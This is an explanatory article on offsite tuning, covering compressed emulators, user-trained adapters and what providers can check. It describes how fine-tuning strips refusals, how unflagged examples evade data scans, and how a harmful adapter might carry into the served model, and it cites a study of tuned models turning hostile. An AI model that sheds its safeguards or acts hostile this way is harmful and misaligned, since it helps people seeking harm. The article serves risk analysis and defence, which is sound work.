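# Harmful fine-tuning through offsite tuning: released emulators and user-trained adapters

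## How offsite tuning works and what each party can see

Offsite tuning is a way to customise a language model when the company that owns it will not share the model and the customer will not share the training data. The company releases a compressed stand-in for its model. The customer trains a small part of the model against the stand-in and sends that part back, and the company inserts it into the original. Xiao, Lin and Han (2023) introduced the method in *Offsite-Tuning* and tested it on language and image models of up to about seven billion parameters. Later work has mostly focused on better compression. Some frameworks for federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data, have also adopted the method (Yao, Tan and colleagues, *ScaleOT*, 2025).

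Fine-tuning a model can remove its safety training, and companies that sell fine-tuning as a service guard against this partly by screening the customer's data. In offsite tuning, the company (the provider) doesn't receive the data, so it can't screen it. Instead, the provider gives the customer (the user) a compressed stand-in for the model, called the emulator, and the user trains and returns a part called the adapter.

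### Fine-tuning, layers, LoRA and refusals

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the model's error on a piece of text. The gradient gives that direction. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model, with a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose.

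Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) and outputs a revised list. Within a layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. GPT2-XL is the running example here because it is one of only two language models on which Xiao and colleagues ran every comparison. OpenAI released it in 2019, and it has 48 layers and 1.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

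Retraining all the weights of a large model is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. They freeze an original weight matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and learn only a change to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is much smaller than d or k.

A square matrix 12,288 wide, the width in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a pair of LoRA matrices with r = 4 has about 98,000. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, anyone who holds W₀ can add BA to it to get a single matrix the same size as W₀.

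Providers train models to refuse harmful requests using examples that pair such a request with a polite "no", as in the set-up of *Antibody* (2026), a paper on defending fine-tuning services. These refusals depend on the same weights that fine-tuning alters, and they are easy to remove. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which five passes over ten harmful examples compromised an OpenAI model for under $0.20. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) reported in a policy brief that a model tuned at that price became receptive to a broad range of harmful requests it had not been trained on, including requests about bomb-making and malware. The researchers concluded that the tuning had removed the guardrails in general and had not added new behaviour. This is usually called harmful fine-tuning, whether it is accidental or deliberate.

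### The protocol, step by step

The provider first divides its model into an adapter and a middle section. In GPT2-XL, the adapter consists of the first two and last two layers, and the 44 layers between them stay frozen. Xiao and colleagues put adapter layers at both ends because layers near the input and output encode different levels of abstraction. When they compared layouts with the same number of trainable layers, splitting those layers between the top and bottom clearly worked better than putting them all at one end.

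Next the provider shrinks the middle by dropping layers at even intervals. To keep k layers out of m, it computes a stride of (m − 1)/(k − 1) and keeps the layers at positions 0, 1 × stride, 2 × stride and so on, rounding down. This always keeps the first and last layers of the middle. For GPT2-XL, m is 44 and k is 16, so the stride is about 2.87 and the provider keeps layers 0, 2, 5, 8, 11 and so on up to 43. The user will receive a working model of 20 layers, made up of these 16 and the two on either side of the middle. At this point, all 20 are exact copies of layers in the provider's own model.

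A provider with computing power to spare can then repair some of the damage by distillation, which means training the small model to reproduce the large one's output. If E is the original middle, E* the shortened one and xᵢ the numbers that reach the middle from the bottom adapter layers, distillation minimises the average squared difference between the two outputs:

L = (1/N) Σ ‖E*(xᵢ) − E(xᵢ)‖²

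Xiao and colleagues distilled the emulator for GPT2-XL with one pass over a thirtieth of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Distillation is optional in the method, but it accounted for most of this model's improvement in perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The untuned full model scored 20.44. Offsite tuning lowered that to 19.69 with an undistilled emulator and to 14.94 with a distilled one.

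The user now trains the adapter on private data on their own machine. The emulator stays fixed. It passes signals up to the top adapter layers and carries gradients back down to the bottom ones, and those gradients only have to be roughly right. With GPT2-XL, the user trains 123 million weights in four adapter layers. Adding LoRA matrices of rank 4 to those layers and training only the matrices cuts the number to 410,000, with no loss in the final result (a perplexity of 14.84). Training the four layers took about 9 gigabytes of memory, compared with 40 for ordinary fine-tuning. The user cannot test the adapter on the full model during training, so Xiao and colleagues chose their training settings by the tuned emulator's score, reasoning that a real user would have nothing else to go by.

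Finally, the user returns the adapter, and the provider replaces the original outer layers with it, keeping the full 44-layer middle. This produces the plug-in model, which the provider can serve immediately, without further training. The published protocol has no step for checking what the adapter does.

Later versions change the components more than the sequence of steps. *ScaleOT* (Yao and colleagues) uses an importance score for each layer to choose which layers to train, anywhere in the stack, and replaces less important layers with small substitute networks. *GradOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) chooses the compression to preserve the adapter's gradients. *EMLoC* (2025) allows LoRA matrices on every weight and corrects them after training for the mismatch between the emulator and the original model, but it is designed to save memory and does not try to keep two parties apart.

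### Three conditions for success

Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for the method. The plug-in model must beat the untuned full model, or the tuning was pointless. It must beat the tuned emulator, or the user would keep the emulator and stop paying. And it must perform almost as well as the full model after ordinary fine-tuning, so that the user does not give up much quality for privacy.

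GPT2-XL meets all three conditions on Wikipedia text, with a perplexity (lower is better) of 20.44 for the untuned model, 17.64 for the tuned emulator, 14.94 for the plug-in model and 13.58 for ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence is weakest for closeness to ordinary fine-tuning. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the plug-in model answered 19.9% correctly and the ordinarily fine-tuned one 26.4%. Xiao and colleagues could not run ordinary fine-tuning on their two largest language models, OPT-6.7B and BLOOM-7.1B, so they had nothing to compare the plug-in model with. *ScaleOT* also lacks this baseline for models of that size.

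The tuned emulator must perform worse than the plug-in model, and this requirement influenced the choice of compression method. Xiao and colleagues tried pruning (deleting individual weights) and quantization (storing weights with fewer digits), but the tuned emulator then did nearly as well as the plug-in model. They preferred dropping layers partly because it weakens the emulator more.

All of these scores measure prediction and question answering. GPT2-XL, OPT and BLOOM are also pretrained models that nobody had trained to refuse, so the experiments could not have shown a loss of refusals.

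### What the provider sees

In hosted fine-tuning, the commercial norm, the user uploads a dataset and the provider trains and runs the model on its own servers. Stanford HAI points out that this lets users change a closed model without access to its parameters. The provider can see the dataset, the training process and the resulting model. *Antibody* assumes a threat model in which the provider fully controls training and the attacker controls only the contents of the dataset.

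Providers use this view to check for harmful fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a scan of the training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, which stops the job if it finds too much. After training, an automated tester holds simulated conversations with the new model, and Microsoft blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists 13 categories in which the company tests a tuned model before release, each with its own pass mark. (OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, new customers lost access on May 7, 2026, and remaining active customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.) In addition to checks on the data and the finished model, *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) includes moderation of the model's answers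 while it is in use.

With open weights, the provider sees none of this. Microsoft tells customers who download a model from its catalogue that they choose where to run it and are responsible for how it processes data. Offsite tuning falls between the two arrangements.

| | Hosted fine-tuning | Offsite tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user holds | No weights | The emulator and the adapter | The full model |
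| Who trains | Provider | User | User |
| What the provider sees of the tuning | The data, the training run and the resulting weights | The returned adapter | Nothing |
| Who runs the tuned model | Provider | Provider | User |

Offsite tuning has an awkward combination of features. The user trains in private, as with open weights, but the provider runs the result on its own machines and under its own name, as with a hosted service.

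Any check before serving therefore has to start from the weights. The provider can subtract the adapter it sent out from the one it got back to recover exactly what the training changed. In the GPT2-XL example, that difference is a list of 123 million numbers. A reviewer can recognize instructions for making a weapon in a training file, but no single number in this list means anything by itself. The provider can also assemble the plug-in model and test its responses to prompts. The tests that OpenAI and Microsoft run after training need only a finished model, so they would work for offsite tuning with little change.

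In offsite tuning, the provider cannot scan the user's data or use any defence that depends on controlling the training. Some published methods mix refusal examples into the user's data or remove suspicious items from it, and a provider cannot do either on a machine it does not control. The provider can still build in a defence beforehand. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), for example, describes preparing one hardened model before any user begins tuning. A provider could derive its emulator from such a model, although it is unclear whether the hardening would survive the loss of 28 layers.

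Scanning the training data gives limited protection. The Stanford HAI researchers also wrote training examples that were not explicitly harmful and that moderation tools did not flag, and 10 to 100 of these were enough to make a model answer a broad range of harmful requests. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* makes the same criticism of filtering, and warns that a model can still perform well at its stated task after its refusals have weakened. A skilled attacker could therefore often get past the scan already, but offsite tuning gives up a check that would have caught careless attackers and users who did not know their files contained harmful text.

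The provider also can't easily ask to see the data. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a hospital that tunes a model on patient records it may not share, and a malicious user can give the same reason for sending only an adapter. The adapter itself may reveal some of the training data. Xiao and colleagues say they have not shown that their method is free of leaks, and they leave open whether someone could reconstruct the data from the adapter and the emulator. If someone could, the provider would have a way to inspect the data, but the hospital would lose its reason for using the method.

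For now, the provider can still see users' live requests. Xiao and colleagues leave the privacy of those requests to other techniques. If a service combined offsite tuning with one of those techniques, such as computing on encrypted requests, the provider could not see the requests either.

### "Privacy" and "safety" in this literature

Readers from AI safety can easily misread the vocabulary of these papers. Xiao and colleagues define privacy to mean that the user cannot share the data and the provider cannot share the model. *GradOT*, by Yao and colleagues, turns the provider's half of this definition into a "privacy protecting" objective, which maximises the performance gap between the tuned emulator and the fully tuned model. A diagram in *ScaleOT* puts the label "Safety↑" next to "Compress↑". "Safety" here means protection of the provider's property, which increases with compression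 because a worse emulator is less worth stealing.

The *ScaleOT* paper mentions attacks on models as a reason not to publish full weights, but its experiments measure only accuracy and perplexity. Neither shows what a user might do with the emulator or put into the adapter. A claim in this literature that a new compression method is "safer" is not evidence that it makes misuse easier or harder. A weak emulator may well be less useful to someone who wants harmful answers, but that would be a side effect, and it has to be measured on harmful requests.

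### Two hazards and a problem of inspection

The emulator and the adapter layers together form a working language model, and the user has all of its weights. A user can therefore train away the model's refusals with no filter on the training data and no test of the result, and without sending anything back to the provider. The potential harm depends on how capable the emulator remains. The provider has a commercial interest in keeping the emulator weak, which also favors safety.

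The user's and provider's interests can diverge when the user returns the trained adapter. Offsite tuning is useful only if what the adapter learns with the emulator also works in the full model, but the protocol cannot limit this transfer to behaviour the provider would approve of. An adapter that has learned to comply with harmful requests might therefore carry that behaviour into the much stronger model that the provider serves. This is an inference from how the method works, since Xiao and colleagues tested only useful skills, on models without refusals. If it holds, the provider has to judge whether an adapter is fit to serve, and whether a bad one can be repaired, from the weights and the assembled model's behaviour, without seeing any of the training text.

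## What the released emulator can do without its refusals

The emulator and its adapter layers form a working model, so sending them out is a model release, but to a chosen customer instead of the public. The model's usefulness to someone seeking help with harm depends on how much ability it keeps after compression and whether it still refuses harmful requests.

### How much ability survives compression

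Xiao and colleagues tested their emulators on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Nearly all the questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right, and only the accuracy above that level reflects any ability. The share of ability that an emulator keeps is then:

retention = (emulator accuracy − 25) / (full-model accuracy − 25)

Before any tuning, the distilled GPT2-XL emulator scored 53.2% and the full model scored 58.2%. Chance is 25%, so the emulator kept about 85% of the full model's margin above chance. The emulator for OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, scored 33.8% against the full model's 65.6%, so it kept about 22% of the margin.

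The OPT-6.7B emulator kept less of the margin than the GPT2-XL emulator, even though it had 22 of its original 32 layers and the GPT2-XL emulator had only 20 of 48. The more likely explanation is distillation, which Xiao and colleagues had enough compute to do for their smaller language models but not for the two largest. Even among undistilled emulators, the number of layers is a poor guide. The BLOOM-7.1B emulator had just 16 of 30 layers but kept 48% of the margin, more than twice as much as the OPT-6.7B emulator. A provider therefore has to test an emulator to find out what it can do, because its size isn't enough to tell.

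These figures are for the emulator as the provider releases it, and training the adapter layers on the task raises them. The OPT-6.7B emulator rose to 45.0%, while the plug-in model reached 66.8%, so the emulator had about 48% of the plug-in model's margin. The GPT2-XL emulator rose to 58.2%, the same score as the full model before tuning.

Results vary more on other benchmarks. On WebQuestions, where the model must produce a fact without answer options, the OPT-6.7B emulator got nothing right before tuning and 8.0% afterwards, against 23.9% for the plug-in model. The tuned GPT2-XL emulator got 18.9%, a percentage point below its plug-in model. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the OPT-6.7B emulator scored about 28% with or without tuning, barely above chance, while the plug-in model scored 52.1%.

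A model damaged in this way can still score well on perplexity. After tuning on Wikipedia text, the OPT-6.7B emulator predicted such text much better than the untuned full model did (a perplexity of 13.48 against 24.24, where lower is better). On ARC-Easy, it scored 20 points below the full model even with tuning. Harmful requests often call for long answers in which every step has to be right, and none of these benchmarks tests that, so ARC-Easy probably overstates how useful a damaged model would be for them.

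### How ScaleOT changes the gap

Dropping layers at even intervals treats them all as equally important. Yao and colleagues work out ScaleOT's importance scores by trial and error. In each round the method keeps half of the layers and puts its substitute networks, called harmonizers, in place of the rest. It then measures how well the patched model predicts text. It tries three such selections and gives each a reward relative to their average:

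rⱼ = exp(−Lⱼ) − (1/3) Σ exp(−Lₜ)

Here Lⱼ is the prediction error of selection j. A positive reward raises the importance of the layers that the selection kept, and a negative reward lowers it. Between these trials, ordinary training adjusts the harmonizers so that the patched model predicts text better. The provider then uses the most important layers as the adapter and, by default, replaces about a quarter of all layers with harmonizers.

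Layer replacement produces a faithful emulator, which helps the plug-in model but makes the provider's property harder to protect. Averaged over eight question-answering benchmarks, the tuned GPT2-XL emulator scored 2.9 points below the plug-in model under the original method and 1.6 points below it with layer replacement.

Yao and colleagues widened the gap again with rank compression. The singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix W as UΣVᵀ, a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Keeping only the r strongest patterns gives the closest rank-r matrix to W. The team compressed only the attention blocks, because compressing the feed-forward blocks hurt the plug-in model as badly as the emulator. The tuned emulator then deteriorated quickly while the plug-in model deteriorated slowly, and the average gap grew to 4.3 points.

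| ARC-Easy accuracy, % | Full model, untuned | Emulator, untuned (share of full model's margin) | Emulator, tuned (share of plug-in model's margin) | Plug-in model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, layers dropped, distilled (Xiao and colleagues) | 58.2 | 53.2 (85%) | 58.2 (91%) | 61.4 |
| OPT-1.3B, layers dropped, distilled (Xiao and colleagues) | 56.9 | 53.9 (91%) | 58.1 (96%) | 59.4 |
| OPT-6.7B, layers dropped (Xiao and colleagues) | 65.6 | 33.8 (22%) | 45.0 (48%) | 66.8 |
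| BLOOM-7.1B, layers dropped (Xiao and colleagues) | 64.9 | 44.1 (48%) | 52.9 (67%) | 66.9 |
| GPT2-XL, layers replaced (Yao and colleagues) | 58.2 | 52.9 (84%) | 58.6 (87%) | 63.5 |
| GPT2-XL, layers replaced, rank compressed (Yao and colleagues) | 58.2 | 37.9 (39%) | 54.4 (76%) | 63.6 |

Rank compression looks much more protective before tuning than after it. The untuned emulator scores 37.9%, which would suggest that it has lost most of the model's ability. Training about a tenth of the weights raises the score to 54.4%, within four points of the full model's untuned score. A provider should therefore measure the emulator after tuning to know how much ability it is releasing.

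The results for OPT-6.7B are more worrying for safety. Yao and colleagues report that the emulator scored 58.1% untuned and 67.8% tuned, while the plug-in model scored about 70%. The emulator therefore kept roughly 82% and 95% of the respective margins, compared with 22% and 48% under simple layer-dropping. They do not specify whether this emulator had undergone rank compression. Better emulators give better plug-in models, so researchers who improve offsite tuning have a reason to make emulators more capable. The commercial requirement that the emulator be worse than the plug-in model doesn't prevent this, since a gap of a few points satisfies it.

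### What retraining can restore

The tuned scores above come from users who follow the protocol and train only the adapter. But a user can also retrain the emulator's own weights, which could repair more of the damage.

Yang, Cao and Zhao (2024), in *LaCo*, tried this kind of repair on models that they had shrunk by merging neighbouring layers. If layer l absorbs the m layers after it, its new weights are:

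θ* = θₗ + Σ (θₗ₊ₖ − θₗ), for k = 1 to m

The surviving layer keeps its own weights and adds the difference between them and the weights of each layer that is removed. The procedure accepts a merge only if the model's final output on a few sample sentences stays close to the original. Applied to Llama2-7B, it cut 32 layers to 23 and removed 27% of the weights, and the average score over a range of benchmarks fell from 46.55 to 37.46. Yang and colleagues then retrained the smaller model on about a billion tokens, which took 28 hours on four data-centre processors. This raised the average to 40.33, recovering a little under a third of the loss. Retraining a shrunken Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese and English model, instead lowered its average from 41.79 to 40.46. Yang and colleagues suspect that their training text was too unlike the text the model had originally learned from.

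Llama2-7B recovered unevenly across the benchmarks behind its average, which matters for misuse. On two benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge, it regained about half of what it had lost. On two exam benchmarks, whose subjects range from school to professional level, it scored 38.89 before the cut, 25.85 after it, and 27.40 after retraining. Guessing gives about 25. Much of the concern about dangerous models involves specialist knowledge, and a day of retraining restored very little of it. But the retraining used a billion tokens, a small amount by industry standards, and a well-funded user could train on far more.

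More recent work suggests that some of the apparent damage is a failure to stop rather than lost ability. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, after pruning had set a share of their weights to zero. With 60% of the weights in the pruned layers removed, the models often repeated the same steps until they hit the length limit. About 40% of the unfinished chains already contained the correct answer. On maths problems that the unpruned 7B model had solved, the pruned model gave a correct final answer 78% of the time overall, and 94% of the time when it finished.

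Nguyen and colleagues improved a pruned model's performance without retraining by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with finishing. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this raised the score of a 14B model at 60% pruning from 37.6% to 42.9%. Retraining raised it to 51.8%, compared with 73.2% for the unpruned model, and raised a 7B model's score from 14.7% to 33.4%.

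These numbers may not apply to emulators. Nguyen and colleagues removed individual weights but kept every layer, and they tested only maths and code. Their retraining text also came from the unpruned 14B model, so the 7B model may have learned something new from a stronger model as well as recovering what it had lost. Still, both studies show that a score measured right after compression can understate what a determined user could get from the model. In the extreme case, someone might reconstruct the full model from the emulator and adapter, a possibility Xiao and colleagues leave open.

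### Removing the refusals

An emulator cut from a safety-trained model might not refuse harmful requests to begin with. The compression experiments above don't settle this, because Xiao and colleagues used models that had never learned to refuse, Yang and colleagues used base models, and Nguyen and colleagues scored only maths and code. The dropped layers might have carried part of the refusal behaviour. Distillation might restore it, but the general text Xiao and colleagues distilled on probably contained few requests that a model would refuse. A provider can check by sending harmful test requests to the emulator before releasing it.

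If refusals do survive, a user can easily remove them. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that the ten-example attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo also worked on Llama-2-Chat. Llama-2-Chat is the closer match to an emulator because Meta had released its weights, so the researchers could train it without going through a provider. Both models are now old, so the result is better evidence of how little data removing refusals can take than of how current systems would respond.

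*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tuned three safety-trained models with 3 to 8 billion weights and then sent them harmful requests from three standard test sets. Another language model graded each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). Tuning on openly harmful examples gave average grades between 3.24 and 4.74. Someone who holds an emulator can use such examples without disguising them, because there is no filter to get past.

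An honest user might also weaken refusals by accident. Stanford HAI found that popular, harmless datasets weakened the guardrails of both models it tested, though less than harmful ones did. Wang and colleagues found that tuning on a standard set of everyday instructions had a small effect, with average grades between 1.00 and 1.69, close to where the models had started.

The grades rose to between 1.92 and 2.82 when Wang and colleagues tuned the models on harmless requests that they had at first tended to refuse, paired with normal helpful answers. Learning to answer these made the models more willing to answer harmful requests too. A content filter flagged none of the examples. Wang and colleagues had built this dataset for the purpose, and the effect was small when such examples made up only a tenth of the training data. But some legitimate users, such as poison-control centres and security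 companies, deal every day with harmless questions that sound dangerous, and tuning on them could plausibly have a similar effect.

But a model that has stopped refusing isn't necessarily much help. When Wang and colleagues used only their specially built examples, 94% of answers in one set of runs contained no refusal phrase, yet the average harmfulness grade was 2.47 out of 5. Attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, would make that model look almost completely compromised. The gap between how often a model answers and how well it answers could be even larger for a heavily compressed emulator, so a provider should grade the content of the answers as well as count refusals.

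Tuning may be less likely to cause other side effects in a small emulator. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tuned 12 open models on computer code with security flaws and checked whether they became hostile or deceptive on unrelated prompts. Only two did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights, and the effect tended to grow with model size (a correlation of 0.67). The study measured unrequested bad behaviour, which is different from a loss of refusals. Stopping the affected runs before the problem appeared would have kept an average of 93% of the coding skill. In offsite tuning, the user decides when to stop, and may have no reason to stop early because a small emulator may show no problem.

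### Dangerous ability and model size

What a user gains by removing a model's refusals depends on what the model could already do. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, defines the safety gap as the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The researchers tested five Llama-3 chat models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and removed refusals either by fine-tuning or by suppressing the internal activity associated with refusing.

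They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. For compliance, they took the questions that a safety classifier had marked as dangerous, reworded them as open-ended requests and counted how often the model answered. They then multiplied the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

A hypothetical model that gets 60% of the questions right and complies with 5% of the requests scores 0.03. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 90%, it scores 0.54. In the experiment, the intact models tended to refuse the dangerous requests, and the stripped ones mostly complied. Because larger models also got more questions right, the gap between their scores widened as the models grew.

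The measure doesn't subtract the marks a model would get by guessing, so a small model that knows nothing and complies with everything still scores well above zero. The product therefore probably understates the true difference between small and large models. Accuracy and compliance are also measured on different kinds of question, and picking the right option in a test is easier than explaining a procedure correctly.

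The Llama-3 models were all intact, so the result may not carry over directly to emulators. A cut-down model can hold far less knowledge than its size suggests. Xiao and colleagues' OPT-6.7B emulator scored 33.8% on ARC-Easy, while OPT-1.3B, a complete model about a fifth the size of OPT-6.7B, scored 56.9%. An emulator's remaining weight count therefore gives only a rough upper limit on how dangerous it might be.

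There is also some evidence that larger models lose less capability when weights are removed. Yang and colleagues removed about a quarter of the weights from models of two sizes in two families and tested them on MMLU, an exam benchmark with four options per question. Llama2-7B fell from 45.9% to 26.5%, almost to chance, while Llama2-13B fell only from 55.6% to 45.9%. Similarly, Baichuan2-7B fell from 54.3% to 31.5%, and Baichuan2-13B from 58.8% to 51.4%. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and all are far smaller than frontier models. But if the pattern continues at larger sizes, experiments on small models will make emulators look safer than they would be in practice.

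### Whether an emulator adds to the danger

A provider could reply that this matters little because capable models are already available to download and anyone can strip their refusals. This argument is about marginal risk, the harm an emulator makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. By this reasoning, an emulator weaker than the best open-weight model adds nothing, since a person with bad intentions would use the open model.

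The argument works well for most of the emulators discussed so far. GPT2-XL, OPT and BLOOM were public before anyone compressed them, so their emulators gave nobody a new ability. The argument also covers any closed model that is no better than the open ones, because compression does not normally make a model more capable.

Closed frontier models are the difficult case. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind them, so an emulator cut from a frontier model would add danger only if compression set it back by less than four months of progress. Retention scores on a school science test don't translate into months. Comparing the emulator with intact models from the same family is more useful, because it shows whether a user would be better off with a smaller intact model.

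If the emulator is made by crude compression, the user would be better off with a smaller, intact model. Even after tuning, the layer-dropped OPT-6.7B emulator scored 45.0% on ARC-Easy, while OPT-1.3B reached 61.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Cutting Llama2-13B by a quarter lowered its MMLU score to that of an intact Llama2-7B, and cutting Baichuan2-13B left it slightly below Baichuan2-7B. If frontier models behave the same way, an emulator would perform like a smaller and cheaper model from the same developer, and open models four months behind the frontier could well match it.

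The marginal-risk argument may not hold for emulators made with better compression. Yao and colleagues' emulator for OPT-6.7B beat OPT-1.3B both before and after tuning, and a frontier emulator of similar quality might well stay ahead of every open model on the task it was tuned for. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each emulator, by comparing that emulator with the best open models of the day on dangerous tasks, after removing the refusals from both.

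A four-month average may also hide larger gaps in particular fields. Developers of open models might remove hazardous chemistry or biology from their training data when a closed provider doesn't. The provider's emulator could then contain knowledge that no open model has, even if it is worse at everything else, and a general benchmark would not detect this.

Not everyone could run a released emulator. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that for a model like GPT-3, an emulator with a third of the middle layers is still huge. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and needs 350 gigabytes of memory to run, so a third of it would need well over 100. That is more than an ordinary home computer has, though a company or government could manage it. Xiao and colleagues also warn that distillation may take too much computation for larger models, which would leave a provider with a weaker, undistilled emulator.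 ScaleOT reduces the computation needed, because for models of around 7 billion weights it trains only 1–2% of the weights during compression.

The emulator can also be compared with models tuned through a hosted service. Stanford HAI found that removing a model's guardrails through a hosted fine-tuning service was as easy and cheap as removing them from an open model. But a hosted provider can watch how customers use the tuned model and shut it down, and it has no such control over an emulator running on someone else's machine. Releasing an emulator may therefore add risk even if it is weaker than the hosted model.

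A provider cannot recall an emulator once it is released. Unlike a publisher of open weights, the provider can choose its customers and bind them by contract, but a single leaked copy could undo both precautions. A copy can also become more useful as people find better ways to retrain damaged models, so a safety test at release gives only a lower bound on what the emulator could later be made to do. An emulator may also help its holder find prompts that defeat the full model's refusals, which would matter even if the emulator itself were too weak to be dangerous.

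The extra danger from any one emulator is temporary, because the emulator doesn't change while open models keep improving. At the current lag, open models would overtake even a perfect copy of today's frontier model in about four months. The danger would last longer if open developers stopped releasing their best models, and a provider that sent out a new emulator with every new model would renew it each time.

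## Why an adapter trained on the emulator works in the full model

The user never trains on the full model, yet the adapter they send back improves it. Xiao and colleagues suggest this happens because the emulator is similar enough to the original middle layers to produce gradients that move the adapter's weights in roughly the right direction. They offer this as an intuition and say the theoretical foundation of their method remains unclear. Later papers have added some theory and tests on much larger models. If the explanation is right, it is also a reason to expect harmful training to carry over to the full model.

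### One training step, followed into the full model

The following derivation does not come from the offsite-tuning papers. It applies a standard approximation from calculus to their set-up.

Let θ be the adapter's weights, which are the same list of numbers whether the adapter is attached to the emulator or to the original middle layers. Let L_E(θ) be the error on the user's data with the emulator in the middle, and L_F(θ) the error on the same data with the full model. Their gradients with respect to θ are g_E and g_F. The user can only compute g_E, and takes a small step against it, with a step size η:

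θ′ = θ − η g_E

For a small enough step, the change in any smooth function is close to the dot product of its gradient and the step (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). For the full model this gives:

L_F(θ′) ≈ L_F(θ) − η (g_F · g_E) = L_F(θ) − η ‖g_F‖ ‖g_E‖ cos φ

Here ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient and φ is the angle between the two gradients. The full model's error therefore falls in proportion to their dot product, which is positive when φ is less than 90 degrees.

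Suppose g_F has length 2, g_E has length 3 and η is 0.01. The step lowers the full model's error by 0.054 if the cosine is 0.9, and by 0.006 if it is 0.1. A step of the same length directly opposite the full model's gradient would lower the error by 0.06, so the cosine is the fraction of the best possible improvement that the user gets. A cosine of −0.2 would raise the error by 0.012.

A cosine of 0.1 is far above chance. Two random directions in a space with 123 million dimensions, one for each adapter weight in GPT2-XL, typically have a cosine of about 0.0001. A user can also make up for a low cosine by taking more steps. If the gradients stayed the same, nine steps at 0.1 would achieve as much as one at 0.9.

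The main weakness of the derivation is that the gradients change during training. Over many steps, the adapter adjusts to peculiarities of the emulator that the full model doesn't share. The approximation also ignores curvature, which matters more as steps get larger. Xiao and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the relevant angle is between g_F and the rescaled step. The result explains why transfer is possible, but it can't predict how much a finished adapter will transfer.

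A layer's gradient depends on its inputs and on the error signal coming back from the output. During training on the emulator, the bottom adapter layers receive the same inputs as they would in the full model, but their error signal has passed through the emulator. The top layers receive inputs that the emulator has distorted. Distillation corrects the top layers' inputs directly and the bottom layers' error signal only indirectly.

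### Choosing the compression to preserve gradients

In *GradOT*, Yao and colleagues build this idea into the compression itself. They treat compression as noise added to the weights. If w is a weight matrix in the middle of the model, the emulator contains w + δ, so deleting a weight of 0.3 is the same as adding −0.3 to it. The provider looks for noise that leaves the gradients almost unchanged but makes the emulator's predictions worse:

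minimise |∇ℓ(w + δ) − ∇ℓ(w)| − λ [ℓ(w + δ) − ℓ(w)]

Here ℓ is the model's error on some sample data and ∇ℓ is its gradient. The first part protects the quality of the plug-in model. The second part rewards a larger error in the emulator, which protects the provider's property, and λ sets the weight of this second part.

Trying every possible compression would take far too long, so Yao and colleagues approximate both parts and give each candidate a score, where lower is better:

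score(δ) = ‖Hδ‖₁ − λ (g · δ)

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Hδ therefore estimates how far the compression shifts the gradient, and ‖Hδ‖₁ adds up the absolute sizes of those shifts. The vector g is the gradient at the original weights, and g · δ estimates how much the compression raises the error. A good candidate has a small ‖Hδ‖₁ and a large g · δ.

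H has an entry for every pair of weights, so the provider cannot compute it in full. Yao and colleagues approximate it one layer at a time, using the layer's inputs and the error signals passed back to it on 1,500 sample questions. In the attention blocks, they break each matrix into simple patterns, as ScaleOT does, but they choose most of the patterns they keep by score rather than strength. In the feed-forward blocks, they use the score to choose whole internal channels to delete. The emulators keep 60% of the weights for the smaller model and 70% for the larger ones. The adapter is again the first two and last two layers.

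| Average accuracy on eight benchmarks, % | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, untuned | 42.5 | 48.4 | 49.8 |
| GradOT emulator, untuned | 27.3 | 40.2 | 41.0 |
| GradOT emulator, tuned | 45.0 | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| Plug-in model, layers dropped without distillation | 46.5 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| Plug-in model, GradOT | 49.8 | 55.4 | 58.2 |

For OPT-1.3B, the plug-in model came within 0.1 points of ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 49.9. The method did not retrain the emulator, and compression took about ten minutes, compared with 60 hours for the original method with distillation. The benefit over simple layer-dropping is clearest on LLaMA-13B. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, the untuned model scored 43.9%. It scored 43.8% with an adapter trained on a layer-dropped emulator and 50.1% with one trained on a GradOT emulator. So transfer can fail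 even on an ordinary task when the emulator is too crude.

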